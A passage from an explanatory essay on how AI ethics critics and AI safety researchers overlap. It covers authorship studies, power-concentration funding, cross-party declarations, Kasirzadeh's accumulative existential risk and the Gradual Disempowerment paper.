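The divide is less clear than the headline figure suggests. Under Roytburg and Miller's classification, 51% of these authors had used keywords from both lists. The published percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two, so these mixed authors were presumably left out or assigned to one side. Researchers can also influence each other through their work without writing a paper together, and Roytburg and Miller deliberately didn't study citations. They also didn't cover reports from organizations like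 AI Now and 80,000 Hours, where much of the argument about power takes place.

80,000 Hours says it knows of only a few dozen people who work on reducing the risk of extreme power concentration through AI, and even fewer who do so full-time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million. Yet about fifty people contributed to AI Now's 2025 survey or commented on it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in government, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general, and it seems to include critics like these in that broader group. Its low count therefore depends partly on whose work it includes. The count leaves out people who spend their careers trying to break up Google, though their work may also help prevent an AI monopoly.

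Political campaigners have found it easier to work with the other side. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter the critics had attacked in 2023, held a meeting in New Orleans that led to a "Pro-Human AI Declaration." The preamble in the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) warns of "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines." The signers of the declaration include Whittaker, the Writers Guild and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarizes a report in The Verge.

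The institute held a larger event in Washington that September. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* reports that Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and that Bernie Sanders promoted a data center moratorium and a public fund that would share out the wealth of AI companies. The magazine doubted that the shared anger at AI's owners would lead to concrete action.

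### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Two academic papers propose links between the critics' concerns and existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from "accumulative" ones. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. In her main scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption gradually destroy trust and weaken institutions. Cyberattacks on power grids then set off a collapse that a healthier society might have survived.

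Whether small harms accumulate like this depends on how quickly a society repairs them. As a rough illustration, suppose AI adds 5 units of damage every year and institutions repair 20% of the accumulated damage. The damage levels off at 25 units, where institutions repair 5 units a year. If AI also weakens the courts and the press, so that institutions repair only 10%, the damage levels off at 50 units. A society that collapses at 40 units would survive in the first case but not in the second, even though AI adds the same amount of damage each year.

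The accumulative argument is most convincing for harms that also damage a society's means of recovery. Michigan's fraud software did a lot of damage, but legislators and others eventually forced the agency to review its decisions. Surveillance that frightened those legislators into silence would be more dangerous. A critic who accepted this argument would have an extra reason to ban some uses of AI, and someone worried about extinction would have a reason to care about courts and newspapers. Kasirzadeh still has to show that the harms would reinforce one another strongly enough to prevent recovery, since societies have recovered from wars and depressions.

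*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, takes the worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' work and extends it to economies and cultures. For example, companies that keep human employees may lose to companies that don't, and the AI companies that grow rich as a result can influence governments. People could permanently lose control of their future without a coup, and even without an AI system trying to take power.

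Much of this would sound familiar to AI Now, which has long argued that companies use AI to weaken workers and public institutions. But Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that can replace most people, and they think even the owners may eventually lose control. Gebru and Bender reject that picture of the technology, and in most of the critics' accounts some people clearly win. A critic could still accept some of the policies the paper discusses, such as measuring how much influence people keep over the economy and taxing the revenue AI generates.

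Public ownership is harder to agree on. Sanders's fund would address Truthout's complaint, since it would give the public a share of the companies' wealth and a role in managing them. But it could bring on the resource curse, because the government might depend on income from its AI shares instead of its citizens' taxes. Norway has a huge oil fund and is still a democracy, but it was one long before it found the oil. Anyone who fears both the companies and the state would want the money to go directly to citizens, under rules that a president couldn't change alone.
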